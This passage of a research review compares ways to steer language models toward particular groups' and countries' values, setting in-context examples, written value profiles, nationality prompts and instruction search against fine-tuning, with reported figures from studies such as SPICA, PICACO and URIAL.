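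Here is how the measures work for a group of two people who rate a refusal, an overview and an opinion, in that order:

| Scenario | First member | Second member | Stability | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 3, 5 | 0 | 2.67 |
| B | 1, 3, 5 | 5, 3, 1 | −2.67 | 2.67 |
| C | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 |

Scenario A is the best example, because both members want an opinion and dislike a refusal. In scenario B they feel just as strongly but want opposite things, and in scenario C both are indifferent. Averaging the ratings would give every response in B and C a 3, making the two scenarios look identical.

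A scenario also has to be relevant to the new request. SPICA combines the measures with similarity:

predicted mismatch = w₁ × similarity + w₂ × stability + w₃ × contrast + c

The mismatch is the distance between the group's ratings of the responses to one request and its ratings of the same kinds of response to another request. A linear regression finds the weights and the constant c for each group, and SPICA retrieves the scenarios with the lowest predicted mismatch. The weights are mostly negative, since higher stability, contrast or similarity usually means a smaller mismatch. But similarity sometimes had a positive weight for the non-religious groups, so scenarios more similar to the request were worse examples in those cases.

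The scenarios SPICA retrieved matched the groups' ratings better than those chosen by similarity. This is weak evidence, because the researchers made the comparison on the same 150 requests they had used to fit the weights, and they say the result isn't surprising. The design also guaranteed only two raters per group for each scenario, so measures of agreement within a group are very noisy.

### What to show from each scenario

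Because a scenario includes good and bad responses, Chen and colleagues compared four prompt formats for presenting it. Each format showed either the group's favourite response alone or its favourite and least favourite together, and gave either the full text of the responses or only instructions describing their strategies. When a format showed both responses, a label such as "appropriate" or "inappropriate" introduced each one.

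In a separate study, 240 participants rated the resulting answers without knowing which system had produced them. With GPT-4o, contrasting full responses worked best, scoring 0.10 points above a control prompt with no examples, followed by a single favoured instruction at 0.07. No format reliably improved Llama 3 8B's scores. When the researchers pooled all four groups into one, GPT-4o did better with instructions than with full responses, so the best format may depend on how much the intended audience agrees.

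### How much SPICA helped

The final test used 75 new requests and 120 new participants. It compared SPICA with ordinary retrieval, which chose examples by similarity and showed only the group's favourite response. With GPT-4o and the contrasting format, SPICA's answers scored 0.053 points higher on average. These are the average differences from the control prompt for each group:

| Group | Similar examples | SPICA |
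|---|---|---|
| Religious Democrats | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Non-religious Democrats | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Religious Republicans | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Non-religious Republicans | −0.11 | +0.05 |

An average gain of 0.053 is tiny, equivalent to one rating in 19 rising by one point while the others stay the same. Even the gain of 0.16 for the two Republican groups corresponds to about one rating in six, which a user might not notice in a few conversations. With Llama 3, the average gain was only 0.005.

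The statistical evidence is also weak. No method was significantly better across all groups. The gains for Republicans had p-values of 0.044 (non-religious) and 0.051 (religious), but a standard correction for testing four groups would require a value below 0.0125. At most about 20 people from each group could have rated the answers written for their group, because a third of the participants rated answers for the pooled group instead.

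SPICA served the groups more evenly than similar examples did. With similar examples, the best-served and worst-served groups differed by 0.24 points, and Republicans preferred answers written without any examples, even though the examples reflected Republican ratings. With SPICA, the difference fell to 0.05 points, and all four groups preferred the answers with examples to those without, though Democrats liked SPICA's answers slightly less than those based on similar examples.

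The retrieval rule may not explain SPICA's advantage, because SPICA's best version showed a good and a bad response from each scenario, while the similarity version showed only a good one. A fairer test would show both responses under both retrieval rules. In the pooled group, stability and contrast brought no benefit, which fits the idea behind them, because a population that mixes four groups has fewer shared norms to find. SPICA offers good reasons to collect individual ratings and look for agreement, but little evidence so far that doing so makes a large difference to users.

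### Whether the examples fit together

Besides stability, which concerns agreement between people on one scenario, recent work suggests that a set of examples should also be consistent across questions. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used a base model to guess a group's survey answers without access to any real ones. Software repeatedly revised the guesses to find a set in which the model could easily predict each answer from the others. The final guesses served as examples for the instruction-tuned version of the same model.

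With Llama 3.1 70B, these guesses worked as well as real majority answers. On questions about 13 countries, the model chose a country's most common answer 71.7% of the time with the guesses and 71.2% with the real answers. For American political affiliations, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%.

The researchers then altered the guesses at random, keeping the same share correct but making the set less consistent. Accuracy fell by roughly eight points on both surveys. In the survey of countries, it dropped to the level of a prompt with no examples. A few errors may do little harm if they are the kind a particular sort of person would make, but random errors don't fit any one sort of person.

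This result suggests caution about combining answers from different subgroups or surveys in one prompt, even when each answer is accurate. It does not justify replacing real answers with plausible ones. The model itself judges which answers are consistent, so its errors are likely to follow its own assumptions about a country. Results for Nigeria and Russia also did not improve significantly over a prompt with no examples, and results for Brazil got worse.

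It also offers a way to decide which answers to collect. For the three countries with the worst results, Mahbub and colleagues replaced four guesses with real answers on the questions where the model was least certain. Accuracy for Nigeria reached 70%, compared with 42% when the four questions were chosen at random. The figures were 76% and 61% for Britain, and 61% and 54% for Indonesia. With only three countries and four answers each, the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain, but the comparison favours asking people the questions the model is least certain about over choosing questions at random.

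### Using examples to score the options

*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the outlook out of the examples and instead describes it as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each value or attribute. The model scores the available responses on those attributes, and a simple calculation chooses the response whose scores are closest to the list. The paper calls this method few-shot comparative regression because the model predicts numerical scores from a few examples while comparing all the responses at once.

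One question was whether it is better to end a relationship amicably or burn all one's bridges. The prompt defines a single attribute, such as care, and includes five similar questions with scored responses, chosen to cover every level of the scale. The model then writes a one-sentence reason and a score from 0 to 100 for each option, and repeats the process for the next attribute.

Suppose the amicable option scores 0.83 for care and 0.50 for liberty, and burning bridges scores 0 and 0.67. For a person whose target is 1 for care and 0.50 for liberty, the distances are

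amicable: √[(1 − 0.83)² + (0.50 − 0.50)²] = 0.17

burning bridges: √[(1 − 0)² + (0.50 − 0.67)²] = 1.01

The method therefore chooses the amicable option. For a target of 0 for care and 1 for liberty, the distances are 0.97 and 0.33, so it chooses the other option. The software can reuse the scores for any number of people without running the model again.

These examples are closer to quality demonstrations than to perspective demonstrations, since they show how to apply a scale, while the target numbers supply the outlook. Adams and colleagues also tried the more common approach of describing the target in words and showing five example questions, each with the response that best matched the target. In four comparisons with small Llama and Mistral models, adding those examples lowered accuracy three times and raised it once, by 0.3 points. They chose the examples most similar to the question,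 so a different selection rule might have worked better.

The scoring examples raised accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.9 points, to about 55% or 56%, on tests where choosing at random would be right about half the time. Model size made a bigger difference on one of the two datasets, which concerned qualities such as helpfulness and level of detail. Accuracy there rose from 59.0% with a 3-billion-parameter Llama to 68.4% with a 70-billion-parameter one. On the other dataset, which concerned moral values, it rose only from 58.1% to 58.9%.

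The method is also slow. The small Llama model took 131 seconds per moral question, but about eight when it chose directly from a written description. The method can only choose between existing responses, and somebody has to turn a person's or group's outlook into numbers. However, a user can see which scores led to a choice and correct them, which is much harder when the outlook is implicit in a set of examples.

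## Choosing between examples and written instructions

A prompt writer can also describe an outlook instead of giving examples of it. Suppose an assistant should answer as a particular woman in Cairo would. The prompt could contain ten of her past answers, a paragraph about what she cares about, a label such as "Egyptian woman, 34, teacher", or an instruction to answer as a person from Egypt would. The last three are shorter than a list of answers and easier to check, but they may leave out much of what the answers reveal.

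### How much each form tells a model about a person

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) measured this loss on six datasets of subjective judgments, such as political opinions and ratings of hate speech. They split each person's judgments into two parts. The first part served as examples, and Gemini 1.5 Pro used it to write a value profile, a short description of the values that might explain those judgments. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model then predicted the second part from the examples, the profile, demographic details or no information about the person.

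The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Gemma for each kind of information and tested it on people who were not in its training data. The results therefore show what a model can extract from each form after practice, which may be more than an ordinary assistant would. Their measure is

usable information = loss without information about the person − loss with it

Suppose the loss is 1.00 with no information, 0.80 with the examples and 0.85 with the profile. The examples reduce the loss by 0.20 and the profile reduces it by 0.15, so the profile preserves 75% of the information the examples provide.

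On the four datasets large enough for firm comparisons, examples generally helped most, and the profiles preserved over 70% of the examples' usable information. Demographic details added little, except on American political opinions, where they predicted answers better than the profiles did because they included political affiliation. One of the four datasets deserves less weight because its "raters" are named values, rights and duties rather than people, and these are unusually easy to describe in words.

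A profile can't contain more about a person than the answers it is based on, but it might be easier for a model without special training to use. Wang, Zhu and Sang's written norms did better than survey examples, and in Jia and colleagues' experiment, adding the original answers to the written summaries helped little. So without special training, a model may do about as well with a good summary as with the examples.

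Several people can share a profile. Sorensen and colleagues also grouped people by which of a few profiles best predicted their ratings. For ratings of toxic language, two profiles preserved 60% of the usable information, one describing a high tolerance for offensive language and the other a sensitivity to harm. Eight profiles did about as well as individual ones. Grouping raters by the two profiles also predicted their ratings better than grouping them by country, so asking a new user a few questions and assigning a ready-made profile may work better than asking where they live. Hate speech ratings were harder to reduce to a few types.

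### From a user's choices to a persona

A profile is only useful if it captures the reasons behind a person's choices, and the choices don't state them. Someone who prefers the longer of two chatbot replies may like detail, or may simply agree with its opinion. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, address this by testing guesses about the reasons:

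1. The model sees a question and two replies, explains which one the user might prefer, and makes a prediction. The software discards the explanation if the prediction is wrong. It repeats this with ten random subsets of the user's choices and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts some other choices by the same user.
2. The model writes a persona from the surviving explanations and the choices they explain.
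3. With the persona in the prompt, the software runs a similar search for the past choices that work best as examples.

The final prompt contains both the persona and the examples. The researchers also tested each part alone on users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and PRISM, the collection of conversations that SPICA drew on. The table shows how often two Llama models predicted which reply a user had preferred:

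| Prompt contains | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 53.7% | 56.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Demographics | not available | not available | 54.1% | 53.9% |
| Persona | 57.4% | 53.7% | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Examples | 55.1% | 62.0% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| Persona and examples | 57.9% | 62.0% | 53.3% | 57.0% |

Guessing would score 50%, and all the scores are low partly because the researchers kept only choices on which automated judges disagreed. With the larger model, the whole gain came from the examples, and the persona alone did no better than an empty prompt. The smaller model may have benefited from the persona on Arena, but the margin of error there is about four points either way. The smaller model reached 61.6% with the full method when the larger model supplied the instructions for writing personas, so the quality of the writing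 matters.

Another check suggests why the personas added so little. PRISM users had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot, and GPT-4o mini judged whether each persona strongly matched its user's statement. Personas from the 70-billion-parameter model matched their own user's statement 56% of the time and a randomly chosen user's statement 46 to 47% of the time. Much of a typical persona is probably true of most people, who tend to want clear and accurate answers.

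The full prompt improved predictions in 12 of 14 comparisons on seven other models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The exceptions were two Gemini 2.5 models on Arena, where Pro's accuracy fell from 68.1% to 66.4%. Ryan and colleagues suspect that Google tuned these models on the public Arena data.

### What a country's name achieves

An instruction to answer as a person from a given country needs no data about anyone, but it relies even more than survey examples do on what the model already associates with the country. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, tested this with ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, in 11 languages. They used 39 questions from the World Values Survey and 24 from the Hofstede Values Survey Module, which scores countries on six dimensions, such as individualism. The results below are from the 2025 preprint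 of the same title.

The researchers compared three prompts. The first asked the question in the local language and told the model to reply as "a human". The second also used the local language but named a nationality, as in "reply from the perspective of a Turkish person". The third named the nationality in English.

| Prompt | Hofstede dimensions, across countries | WVS questions, across countries | WVS answers, within the target country |
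|---|---|---|---|
| Local language, "a human" | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Local language, nationality | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| English, nationality | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

These are average correlations between the models' answers and people's, where 1 is a perfect match. The first two columns measure whether the models' answers differ from country to country as people's do. The last column measures whether a model gives high and low answers to the same questions as the people of the country it is supposed to represent.

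Changing the language altered the models' answers about as much as naming a nationality did, but the changes corresponded poorly to real differences between countries. When no nationality was named, the models' answers were less like Russians' answers if the questions were in Russian than if they were in the other languages, by 0.10 on average. Writing in their own language may therefore not be enough to give users answers suited to their country.

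The nationality prompts also improved the fit only to a degree. When the models answered in English as an Indian person, their answers had a correlation of 0.20 with those of Indians and 0.72 with those of Americans. The full results also allow the wrong-country comparison that was missing from Choenni and Shutova's experiment. For six of the 11 countries, asking for an Arab person's perspective produced a closer match than asking for the country's own:

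| People surveyed in | Prompt naming their own nationality | Prompt asking for an Arab person |
|---|---|---|
| India | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Turkey | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Iran | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Russia | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Brazil | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| China | 0.43 | 0.46 |

The Arab prompt moved the models furthest from their usual answers, which most resembled those of Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. The most likely explanation is that it made the models' answers more religious and traditional in general, which also brought them closer to those of several other countries. Matching India's answers seems to have required a much larger shift than the word "Indian" produced.

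In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) found a related problem in three open models, where pushing a model along one of the World Values Survey's two main cultural dimensions also moved it along the other. The two dimensions are also correlated among people, so part of this movement is realistic.

### Answering as someone or predicting their answer

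Newer models' answers still depend a good deal on how the prompt mentions the country. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models (Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) in 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic in Egypt and Spanish in Mexico. It compared four prompts, all in the local language. The first gave only the question, and the others added the equivalent of "I am from Egypt", "Answer as if you are from Egypt" or "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?"

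Their score for each prompt is

directional alignment = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

where B is the model's answer in English with no country mentioned, R is its answer to the prompt being tested, H is the spread of human answers, and d is a distance from 0 to 1. A positive score means that the prompt brought the model closer to the people surveyed.

| Model | Language only | "I am from…" | "Answer as if…" | "How do you think…" |
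|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

For GPT-5.4, the best prompt reduced the distance from 0.343 to 0.270, a drop of about a fifth. This somewhat understates the improvement, because a single answer can never exactly match a divided population. If people split 70 to 30 on a yes-or-no question, the majority answer has a distance of 0.3 and the minority answer 0.7. If every question were like that, the reduction of 0.073 would mean a net switch to the majority answer on about 18% of questions.

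For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, asking for a prediction worked better than asking for role-play in all 13 settings, and for Qwen it worked better in 11. Claude showed hardly any difference. Role-play may let a model mix the country's views with its usual ones, while a prediction has a factual answer. Every version of the prompt ended by telling the model to choose the option closest to "your view" if unsure, which may have weakened the country prompts. Gemini's score excludes the 21% of questions for which the researchers could not recover an answer to the prediction prompt, often because the model refused.

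Using the local language alone worsened the fit for three of the four models, and telling Qwen the user's country worsened it slightly. Even the prediction prompt moved Qwen away from people in Britain (−0.020), Canada (−0.030) and the United States (−0.012). The models' usual answers are already fairly close to those countries', so a prompt that causes a large change can easily overshoot. The biggest improvements were on questions about religion and in places whose values differ more visibly from the models' usual answers, such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China. Trust in institutions remained difficult to match, and GPT-5.4, for example, missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report.

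In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) obtained broadly similar results with the Hofstede questionnaire. Naming a country in the system prompt moved seven of eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, closer to the intended culture. The models had trouble with Japan and China, even though two of the eight are from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In the ten-model study, Japan was among the best-matched countries on World Values Survey questions, so success with one questionnaire doesn't guarantee success with another.

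### One instruction for several values

Naming a country in a prompt implies many values without listing them. A prompt writer may instead want an answer to reflect a particular set of values, such as tradition and benevolence, but models tend to neglect some of them. *PICACO* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) uses software to search for an instruction that brings out all the values in the set.

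The search is based on total correlation, a measure of how strongly several quantities depend on one another. The version in PICACO measures how much of the dependence among the target values an answer accounts for:

TC(V; y | x) = [I(v₁; y | x) + … + I(v_K; y | x)] − I(V; y | x)

Here x is the question, y is the answer, and V is the set of values v₁ to v_K. I is mutual information, which measures how much the answer reveals about a value. Suppose an answer carries one bit of information about each of two values. If the bits are separate, the answer carries two bits about the pair, and the total correlation is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If the same content reveals both values, the answer carries only one bit about the pair, and the total correlation is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. An answer therefore scores higher when it addresses the values together than when it addresses them separately.

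The software can't calculate this directly, so it works with an approximation. Leaving out a term that compares the answers with ordinary ones, the score of an answer is

β × [log q(v₁ | x, y) + … + log q(v_K | x, y)] − log q(s | x, y)

Each q(v | x, y) is GPT-4o mini's estimate of how well the answer expresses a value. The last term penalises answers that merely repeat the few sample texts, s, used to illustrate the values, and β sets the balance between expressing the values and avoiding repetition. The logarithms sharply lower the score when an answer neglects a value. Estimates of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average as 0.5 and 0.5, but their logarithms add up to −2.4 instead of −1.4.

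The search then alternates between improving the answers and improving the instruction:

1. Generate answers to 50 questions with the current instruction, add them to those from earlier rounds, and keep the ten highest-scoring answers to each question.
2. Generate new instructions and keep the one that makes those answers most likely, giving more weight to the better ones.
3. Return to the first step, for up to ten rounds.

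The result is a single instruction that can be used with any question. Jiang and colleagues tested it on sets of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. Their "Confucian" set contains benevolence, conformity, tradition and security, and their "liberal" set contains universalism, self-direction, hedonism and stimulation. A third set combines eight aspects of helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 5. The table compares PICACO with two methods that use demonstrations, URIAL and CICL, and with OPRO, which also optimises instructions but does not use total correlation.

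| Method | GPT-3.5: Confucian | GPT-3.5: liberal | GPT-3.5: helpful and harmless | Llama 3.1 8B: Confucian | Llama 3.1 8B: liberal | Llama 3.1 8B: helpful and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.41 | 2.66 | 3.89 | 3.29 | 2.67 | 3.98 |
| Plain instruction | 3.31 | 2.73 | 4.08 | 3.16 | 2.65 | 3.98 |
| CICL | 3.37 | 2.84 | 4.08 | 3.24 | 2.70 | 3.91 |
| URIAL | 3.62 | 3.03 | 4.10 | 3.53 | 3.03 | 4.09 |
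| OPRO | 3.71 | 2.96 | 4.29 | 3.44 | 2.93 | 4.11 |
| PICACO | 3.79 | 3.14 | 4.26 | 3.47 | 2.99 | 4.11 |

PICACO did better than URIAL with GPT-3.5, but URIAL was slightly ahead on both sets of Schwartz values with Llama. URIAL's handwritten examples were therefore a strong alternative to PICACO's elaborate search. They did worse on 72 prompts from an outside benchmark that included new kinds of task, such as creative writing and replies to online threads. On these prompts, URIAL lowered GPT-3.5's Confucian score from 3.49 to 2.65 and its liberal score from 3.21 to 2.73, while PICACO raised them to 3.60 and 3.32. This may be because examples demonstrate a format as well as values, and a format that suits advice may not suit a story.

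These tests provide little evidence about serious conflicts between values. The values within each Schwartz set are mostly compatible, and Jiang and colleagues describe the method as mainly for values that don't conflict. They tried two opposed pairs, including tradition and hedonism, only as illustrations. They also noticed that some answers scored well by naming the values and adding generic remarks, so they adjusted the scores for relevance. A plain instruction worked much better with o4-mini, a reasoning model, than with the two older models, though PICACO still improved on the instruction.

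### When to use examples and when to use words

If only the intended respondents' country is known, a good first attempt is to ask the model to predict how someone there would answer. This instruction takes about a dozen tokens. Five survey statements take perhaps a hundred, so length is hardly a reason to leave them out, but examples from chatbot conversations are much longer. At URIAL's rate of about 1.5 tokens per word, ten choices between pairs of 200-word replies would take some 6,000 tokens, compared with about 225 for a 150-word persona.

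People can also correct a written profile of their values. If it wrongly says they put individual liberty above collective safety, they can change that sentence, whereas few people could tell what a model would infer from ten of their ratings. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people edit their profiles or write their own, although they have not yet tested how well people feel the profiles represent them. They also warn that different values could explain the same ratings, and that people may not want a system to infer their values at all. Showing users their profile is therefore a sensible precaution, but they may not object to one vague enough to fit almost anyone.

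Labels are the most likely to produce stereotypes, because the model has to supply everything else. In the ten-model study, Llama sometimes began its answers as a Russian person with "Comrade". Gemini, answering as a Dutch person, described an ideal job as leading bicycle tours past windmills, cheese factories and tulip fields. Real answers are better evidence of what a person or group thinks, if they are typical. They can also work alongside a label, as they did in Lyu and colleagues' experiment.

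Examples are hardest to replace with written instructions when people can recognise what they want but can't describe it. A user may be able to tell an affectionate joke from a cruel one without being able to state the rule, and a profile that says "enjoys gentle humour" leaves the model to decide which jokes count as gentle. An example of each kind, labelled with the user's verdict, would show the model much more precisely where the user draws the line.

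## Choosing between examples and fine-tuning

Examples and written instructions have to be in the prompt for every request. Fine-tuning takes more work at the start, but a fine-tuned model can often do without those examples and instructions. Researchers have compared in-context examples with fine-tuning on the same data for general assistant behaviour, and the better choice depends mainly on the amount of data and the length of the conversations. There is less evidence on cultural values, partly because some studies that fine-tune a model for a country don't compare it with a well-prompted model.

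### URIAL against the developers' own assistants

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compared nine base models, prompted with URIAL, to the assistants their developers had built from them. The main test was MT-Bench, which has 80 questions in eight categories, including coding, mathematics, role-play and writing. Each question has a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades both answers from 1 to 10. The table shows seven of the nine pairs.

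| Model | First answer: URIAL | First answer: assistant | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: assistant | Average: URIAL | Average: assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 | 6.67 | 6.85 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 | 6.27 | 7.64 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 | 6.40 | 8.74 |
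| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 | 6.13 | 8.00 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 | 7.71 | 8.52 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 | 6.50 | 8.99 |

The assistants had a higher average than URIAL in all nine pairs. Seven of the nine URIAL scores come from URIAL's own code repository, so a set-up that put URIAL at a disadvantage is unlikely to explain the gap. URIAL did better only on first answers, and only with Llama 2 70B and the earlier Mistral model, both from 2023.

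Across the nine pairs, URIAL trailed by an average of 0.84 points on first answers and 2.04 points on follow-ups. Most of the difference between 6.40 and 8.74 for Llama 3 70B therefore comes from the follow-ups. This is not very surprising, since none of URIAL's three examples includes a follow-up.

How well examples compare with fine-tuning also depends on the subject. With Llama 3.1 8B, URIAL scored 9.00 on humanities questions and the assistant scored 9.80, but on mathematics URIAL scored only 3.25 and the assistant 6.50. This fits Lin and colleagues' expectation that mathematics might still need fine-tuning. With GPT-4, however, the base model was close to the assistant in mathematics and far behind in the humanities. Each category has only ten questions, so these figures are rough.

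### How much the examples contribute

Part of URIAL's success comes from how the software picks tokens. At a temperature of 0 it always picks the most probable token, while higher temperatures give less probable tokens a better chance. A repetition penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less probable. Lin and colleagues' code used a temperature of 0 and a penalty of 1.15, whereas MT-Bench normally varies the temperature by topic and applies no penalty.

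With Lin and colleagues' settings, the base version of Mistral v0.2 scored about 6.6 on first answers without examples and 7.0 with URIAL. For Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 6.25 and 6.95. The examples added only 0.4 to 0.7 points. Mistral's official assistant scored about the same whatever the settings, so fine-tuning had also made the model less sensitive to them.

However, MT-Bench may understate how much examples help. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a judge model to compare each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and corrects for answer length. Base Mistral's win rate rose from 2.9% without examples, but was still only 12.5% with three examples from a good instruction dataset.

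Zhao and colleagues also tried every subset of URIAL's three examples, with and without its written rules. More examples improved Mistral's first answers but worsened its follow-up answers, while the rules made no clear difference to either. The rules may still matter for safety, which MT-Bench hardly tests.

Researchers broke the link between questions and answers in several ways to find out what a model learns from an example. The table shows the first-answer scores.

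| Contents of the prompt | Mistral v0.2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| URIAL's answers, each moved to another of its questions | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Answers to other questions in the same category | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| Answers to questions in other categories | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Correct pairs | 6.99 | 6.95 |

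The answers alone work almost as well as complete pairs, which suggests that a model mostly needs to see the style of answer. But mismatched pairs are worse than no examples, especially when the answer has the wrong style for the question. With six examples, Llama scored 7.81 with correct pairs and 2.13 when the answers were shifted to other questions. Min and colleagues found in 2022 that random labels did little harm in classification tasks. But a wrong label still shows which labels are possible, while a long answer to a different question presumably shows the model that answers need not address the question. Anyone who assembles prompts automatically should therefore check that each question is still paired with its own answer.

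URIAL's examples also made an existing assistant, the instruction-tuned version of Mistral v0.2, slightly worse. Its score fell from 7.92 to 7.58 on first answers and from 7.18 to 6.48 on follow-ups. When the prompt contained only the example questions, the score for first answers dropped to 4.29, partly because the model sometimes tried to answer all of them. Examples of general good conduct are thus mainly useful for base models. An assistant may still benefit from examples of something it couldn't otherwise know, such as a house style.

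### Adding examples and choosing them carefully

Lin and colleagues used at most eight examples. Zhao and colleagues could use many more, because Mistral v0.2 has room for about 50 and Llama 3.1 for more than 200. They drew examples at random from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 questions and answers that a strong model wrote by combining randomly chosen skills.

First-answer scores rose until the prompt contained about 10 to 30 examples, then levelled off. Llama's score fell slightly with more than 100. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 11.6% with three examples to 15.1% with ten, but only to 15.5% with 50. Follow-up answers got worse as more examples were added, eventually falling below those of the base model with no examples.

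Performance probably plateaus because the examples convey a style, and a few are enough for that, as the Bayesian account would predict. In translation and classification, performance can keep improving with many more examples.

Adding one well-chosen example helped as much as adding dozens of random ones. The researchers tested each of 100 SkillMix examples as a fourth example in the URIAL prompt and kept the one with the best MT-Bench score, then repeated the search twice with fewer candidates. The first example they added raised Llama's first-answer score from 6.95 to 7.61, and all three together raised it to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for the official assistant.

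The search used the test questions, so some of this gain is probably overfitting. On AlpacaEval, the first added example raised Llama's win rate from 7.3% to 8.6% but lowered Mistral's from 8.2% to 7.5%. Examples found for one model also gave mixed results on others. The selection is therefore worth repeating when the base model changes, using questions outside the final test.

Weak answers to follow-up questions are easier to fix. GPT-4o turned each example into a short conversation by writing a second question and answer. With Llama, extending URIAL's three examples this way raised the follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding three two-turn SkillMix examples under a separate heading raised it to 6.71. With Mistral, the same additions raised the score from 5.55 to 6.31. These improvements closed roughly half the gap to the official assistants. Adding six conversations worked no better than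 adding three.

### The same examples as a prompt and as training data

The fairest comparison in Zhao and colleagues' work uses the same SkillMix examples either in a base model's prompt or as data for fine-tuning that model. Comparing a prompted base model with an official assistant is less fair, because the assistant has had far more training than any prompt can imitate.

With Mistral, prompting with examples and fine-tuning on them gave about equally good first answers for up to 50 examples, and fine-tuning was better beyond that. With Llama 3.1, prompting was better between 3 and 30 examples. Fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best score from 20 or 30 examples in the prompt. A team with a few dozen good examples therefore has little reason to start with fine-tuning if it only needs single answers. Surprisingly, training on as few as three examples didn't ruin either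 model.

Fine-tuning was consistently better than in-context examples on follow-ups. Answers to follow-ups kept improving with more training data, and Mistral almost matched its official assistant, although every training example had only one turn. The same examples made these answers worse when placed in the prompt, perhaps because the prompt puts the model in a document where each exchange ends after one answer, while fine-tuning changes how it answers in general. Zhao and colleagues didn't train on their two-turn examples, so the size of fine-tuning's advantage with good multi-turn data is unknown.

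Example quality mattered for both methods. Both scored clearly lower with random examples from Evol-Instruct, an older and larger instruction dataset, than with examples from SkillMix.

The researchers also compared Mistral's next-token probabilities under each method with those of the plain base model, at each position in 25 SkillMix answers. URIAL changed the probabilities a good deal for the first few tokens and hardly at all after that, while fine-tuning on just three examples changed them throughout the answer. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' finding that chat models and base models differ most at the start. In both studies, though, each model was continuing an existing good answer, which may have had the same effect as the examples.

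### Why URIAL did better in its own evaluation

Lin and colleagues found URIAL about as good as fine-tuning, and sometimes better, in large part because of the models they tested. Their study included Llama 2 70B and the earlier Mistral, and URIAL also nearly matches the developers' fine-tuned versions of both on MT-Bench. Developers' fine-tuning had improved by the time of Llama 3, which was released after the study.

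The questions also differed. Only 8% of the original test came from MT-Bench, which gives more weight to coding, mathematics and reasoning. The original test graded single answers on qualities such as engagement and clarity, which favors URIAL's friendly numbered lists. Those lists help less when a follow-up asks the model to rewrite its answer under a new constraint.

The two evaluations are therefore compatible. With URIAL, a base model can answer single, ordinary questions pleasantly, but URIAL is a weaker substitute for fine-tuning in technical work or conversation. All the models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, and in these results the developers' fine-tuned assistants were improving relative to base models prompted with URIAL.

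### What a base model can already produce

A prompt might work less well than fine-tuning because fine-tuning adds something new to the model, or because a few examples are a poor way to bring out what the base model already has. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) investigated this by trying to get base models to reproduce the answers of their fine-tuned versions. They tested 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models on 434 short controversial questions, such as whether the gender wage gap is a myth, and 50 open requests for explanation or advice.

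They measured the similarity of two answers by their shared vocabulary, after reducing words to their stems:

overlap = number of different stems in both answers / number of different stems in either answer

If two answers each have 100 distinct word stems and share 50, they have 150 distinct stems between them, so the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. An assistant words its answers differently each time, so even two of its own answers to the same question overlap only partly. For Llama 2's chat model, this overlap averaged 0.36 on the controversial questions and 0.34 on the open requests. If a base model's answers overlapped with the chat model's by similar amounts, they would be about as close to the chat model's answers as those answers are to each other.

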